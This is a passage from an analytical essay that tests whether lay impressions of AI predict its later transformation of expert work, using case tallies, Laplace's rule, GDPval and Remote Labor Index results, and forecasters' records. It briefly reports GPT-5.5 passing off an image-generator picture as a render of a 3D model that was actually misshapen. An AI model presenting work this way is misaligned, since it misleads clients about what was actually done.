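As with radiology, the starting date is poorly supported, because it is based on insiders' promises and there is little evidence of how the public reacted to the tools. It is also unclear whose work the tools should have transformed, though typists and call-centre staff are reasonable candidates. Dictation programs were on sale by the late 1990s and probably helped some people who typed for a living, so speech recognition is a clear false alarm only for the strong form of the rule.

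### The tally

With *L* at five years, the verdicts are:

| Field | First lay impression | Weak form (useful to experts) | Strong form (transformative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | March 2023, doubtful | Hit | Hit, if solving problems is what counts |
| Programming | March 2023 | Hit, for large projects | Hit, but doubtful |
| Law | March 2023 | Hit, tentatively | Unfinished until March 2028 |
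| Machine-learning research | August 2024, doubtful | Hit, tentatively | Unfinished until August 2029 |
| CAD | July 2026, tentative | Unfinished | Unfinished until July 2031 |
| Radiology | 2016, doubtful | Probably a false alarm | False alarm |
| Speech recognition | 1990s, doubtful | Unclear | False alarm |
| Protein structure | None before experts benefited | Missed case | Missed case, for specialists |
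| Hurricane forecasting | None before experts benefited | Missed case | Missed case, arguably |

The strong form of the pattern has two hits, two false alarms, two missed cases and three unfinished cases. AI has therefore arguably transformed experts' work in four of these fields, but it impressed laypeople beforehand in only two of them.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a few cases into a probability. After *s* successes in *n* cases, it puts the chance of success in the next case at

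(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The formula assumes that every success rate seemed equally likely at the start, and that the cases are independent and share the same rate. The answer depends heavily on which cases one counts:

| Cases counted for the strong form | Hits | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| The same, plus radiology and speech recognition | 2 of 4 | 50% |
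| The same, plus law, if AI hasn't transformed it by March 2028 | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| The same five, with mathematics and programming as one case | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| Radiology, speech recognition and law only | 0 of 3 | 20% |

Even if the assumptions were true, two hits in five cases would leave the success rate very uncertain, with a 90 percent chance that it was between 15 and 73 percent. Laplace's rule is also easy for forecasters to beat. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose predictions did much better than the rule. Their advantage was smaller on the 56 questions about AI.

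The assumptions are false because people chose the cases after they knew the results. Mathematics and programming suggested the rule in the first place, so testing it on them is circular. Speech recognition is in the table because it is a famous disappointment, which biases the count against the rule. The last row leaves out mathematics and programming, but the three remaining cases aren't a fair sample either.

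Mathematics and programming are also far from independent. The same general-purpose models improved both, and a model that writes better code can also write better formal proofs. If progress on those models had stalled in 2024, both cases would probably have failed, so together they count as more than one case but less than two.

The result also depends on which starting dates are chosen. Mathematics may not test the rule if the Olympiad medals of 2025 were what first impressed laypeople. Protein structure becomes a hit for the weak form if newspaper headlines from 2020 count as evidence that laypeople were impressed. Someone who wanted a particular result could get it by changing two or three dates, without saying anything clearly false.

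Fields in which AI neither impressed nor helped anyone are missing from the evidence. There must be many, but people seldom write about them. Without them, nobody can tell whether lay impressions improve a forecast.

### Measuring many occupations at once

Two benchmarks avoid part of this problem by testing AI on many kinds of work, chosen without regard to what had impressed the public. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's benchmark, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, a sales manager has to prepare a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. According to Epoch AI, an expert then compares the model's result with a human professional's without knowing which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons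 it wins or ties.

When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professionals on nearly half the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.5 scored 84.9 percent in April 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3 percent. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra in September did not include GDPval. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still uses GDPval's tasks, and in late November Claude Opus 5.5 led by less than the margin of error. But this benchmark ranks models against one another, so it doesn't show how they compare with people.

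The *Remote Labor Index* is much harder. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 finished projects they bought from freelancers, including animations, product designs, floor plans and music. The freelancers had spent a median of 11.5 hours on each and charged a median of $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds only if they judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

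| Remote Labor Index | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 still led in July 2026, with a score that amounts to 38 of the 240 projects, up from six at the launch. With so few projects, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 20 percent.

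GPT-5.5 matched professionals on about 85 percent of GDPval's tasks and 6 percent of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The main reason is more likely to be the kind of output than the greater length of the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes but could not reliably transcribe music. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes GDPval as mostly research and writing that usually results in office documents, whereas the Remote Labor Index consists largely of work that people look at or listen to.

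However, the two scores have grown at similar rates. Measured as odds, both have doubled about every three months. GDPval's best score rose from roughly 1 to 5.6 in seven months, and the Remote Labor Index's rose from 0.026 to 0.19 in just under eight. If that rate continued, the best agents would match freelancers on half the Remote Labor Index projects in early 2027.

That projection is fragile, because part of the improvement came from better test conditions. Agents originally had one hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run.

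One of the floor-plan projects shows how a layperson could be misled. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking one, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was plain and misshapen. In a CAD project, Fable 5's engagement ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but a close look at the prongs holding the stone showed that it wasn't professional work.

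An AI judge made a similar mistake on a larger scale. The researchers had adjusted it to agree with human evaluators about older models, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent. The researchers think it passed too many because it couldn't operate the professional software well enough to inspect the files. It still ranked the models almost correctly. Lay impressions may likewise show fairly well which of two tools is better, but not whether either is good enough.

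AI's abilities are therefore spreading beyond text and code, though in July the best agent still failed on five out of six freelance projects. Neither benchmark shows that the whole pattern is spreading, because neither measures when laypeople were impressed or how much experts gain. A nearly finished animation might save a professional a day or might force them to start again, but it would count as a failure either way.

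High scores may also be weak evidence about whole jobs, because GDPval's tasks contain all the necessary information and involve no discussion with a client or colleague. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored perfectly, people would keep their jobs but delegate and check more of their work, as programmers now do. That change would satisfy the strong form of the rule, but national statistics show little sign of it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) found no evidence of transformation in seven of twelve economy-wide indicators as of May. National figures can easily miss a change in a few professions, however. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, reported that clients were asking for different mixes of skills and offering larger budgets for projects related to AI.

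### How other forecasters have done

A rule of thumb doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth using if the alternatives are worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen within six months, one should have expected it within six to eighteen.

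| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
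| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, half of whom expected the event to happen in 2054 or later. Todd gave it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

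Todd is only one commentator, and he chose the questions and graded himself, but most of the misses are too large for the choice of questions to explain. They mainly concern what models can do and how much people pay for them. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. His review is therefore good evidence that people underestimate how soon tools become capable, which supports the weak form of the rule. It gives much less support to the strong form, which also depends on how quickly professions change.

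Ajeya Cotra, who specialises in such forecasts, had to revise one within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with only a 20 percent chance of exceeding roughly 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that 24 hours was no longer plausible and that her new guess was more than 100 hours.

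The new guess may be hard to check, because even a precise forecast can become uncheckable when models outgrow the test. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated some of the runs. R&D World reported that one method gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the numbers robust.

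AI researchers have sometimes forecast progress too early and sometimes too late. In 2016, Katja Grace surveyed 352 of them about when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. When Alexander graded the answers several years later, AI was behind the median forecast on six milestones and ahead of it on six. A new panel answered the same questions in summer 2022. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than this panel's median forecast. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey, though the panel had expected them to take between four and ten years.

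The 2022 panel was also bad at predicting the order in which AI would reach milestones. The correlation between expected and actual timing was only 0.1 to 0.2. The experts expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds first, but it wrote history essays while that milestone was still unmet.

### What the rule adds

The best argument for the rule is that it is easy to use and would have corrected a common mistake. Someone who noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4's mathematics impressed laypeople, and who set *L* at four years, would have predicted that AI would transform mathematics by March 2027. Measured by solved problems, that forecast came true months early, and it was far better than the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers nearly two years later. The researchers probably knew too much about what the models of the day got wrong. Someone using the rule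 ignores those faults and assumes they will disappear, which in recent years has usually been a good assumption.

But someone who applied the rule in the same month to GPT-4's bar exam result would have predicted that AI would transform law by March 2027 as well. That date is three months away, and there is no sign that lawyers' work has changed nearly so much. The rule gives no way to distinguish the two fields, and it would have led to the same prediction for the speech systems of the 1990s. Such errors can harm anyone who has to choose between fields. A student deciding whether to train as a radiologist in 2016 needed to know whether this particular demonstration would lead to a change in the profession, and could not work that out from a general tendency for tools to improve.

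The rule also looks more accurate because people have tested it while general-purpose models were improving quickly. In such a period, almost any forecast of "soon" does well, even one that ignores lay impressions. Forecasts of "soon" did badly for speech recognition. A forecaster could do better by also considering what makes the wait short or long, such as how easily experts can check a result. Those explanations came from the same cases, though, and need testing on new ones.

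### Predictions for CAD and machine-learning research

CAD and machine-learning research can provide such a test if the criteria are fixed before anyone knows the result. The thresholds below are somewhat arbitrary, and the deadlines use *L* = 5.

| Field | Form | Deadline | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Weak | 31 July 2031 | In a randomised trial with at least 50 working mechanical engineers, agents cut the time until another engineer approves a part for manufacture by at least 20 percent |
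| CAD | Strong | 31 July 2031 | In a representative survey, most mechanical engineers who design parts say that agents make the first version of most of their new CAD models |
| Machine-learning research | Strong | 31 August 2029 | Most researchers with a paper at that year's main machine-learning conferences say that agents design and run most of their experiments |

If "a few years" means three, the deadlines become July 2029 and August 2027. The weak form for machine-learning research is missing because it appears to have come true already.

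The CAD predictions ignore benchmark scores because the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leave almost no room for improvement on the first version of BenchCAD. The trial has to include tolerances and real approval, since engineers still can't leave those to an agent. If nobody runs the trial by 2031, the weak form will remain untested, and the tools' apparent popularity won't make it a correct prediction.

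In machine-learning research, the survey should include universities and smaller companies, because otherwise the field could count as transformed on evidence from a few wealthy laboratories. Company safety thresholds can't replace the survey. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but that threshold concerns how much a model could speed up AI development, and agents could change most researchers' daily work without crossing it. The prediction also needs to cover the possibility that companies no longer employ many people to do this work by 2029. That would count as a transformation, although the rule's defenders usually mean that the tools will help experts.

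Two fields are too few to establish how reliable the rule is. GDPval's 44 occupations would make a better sample, because OpenAI chose them by their pay and their sectors' share of GDP. Other fields could be added before their outcomes are known. History is one example. Humphries (2026) writes in *No More Muddling Through* that agents can now follow the research process from start to finish, whereas a year earlier they produced dull papers with invented quotations.

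Researchers could record now whether laypeople find AI's work in each occupation impressive, then survey the experts in 2031. They would need to include occupations in which the public has noticed nothing, to see whether AI transforms those just as often.
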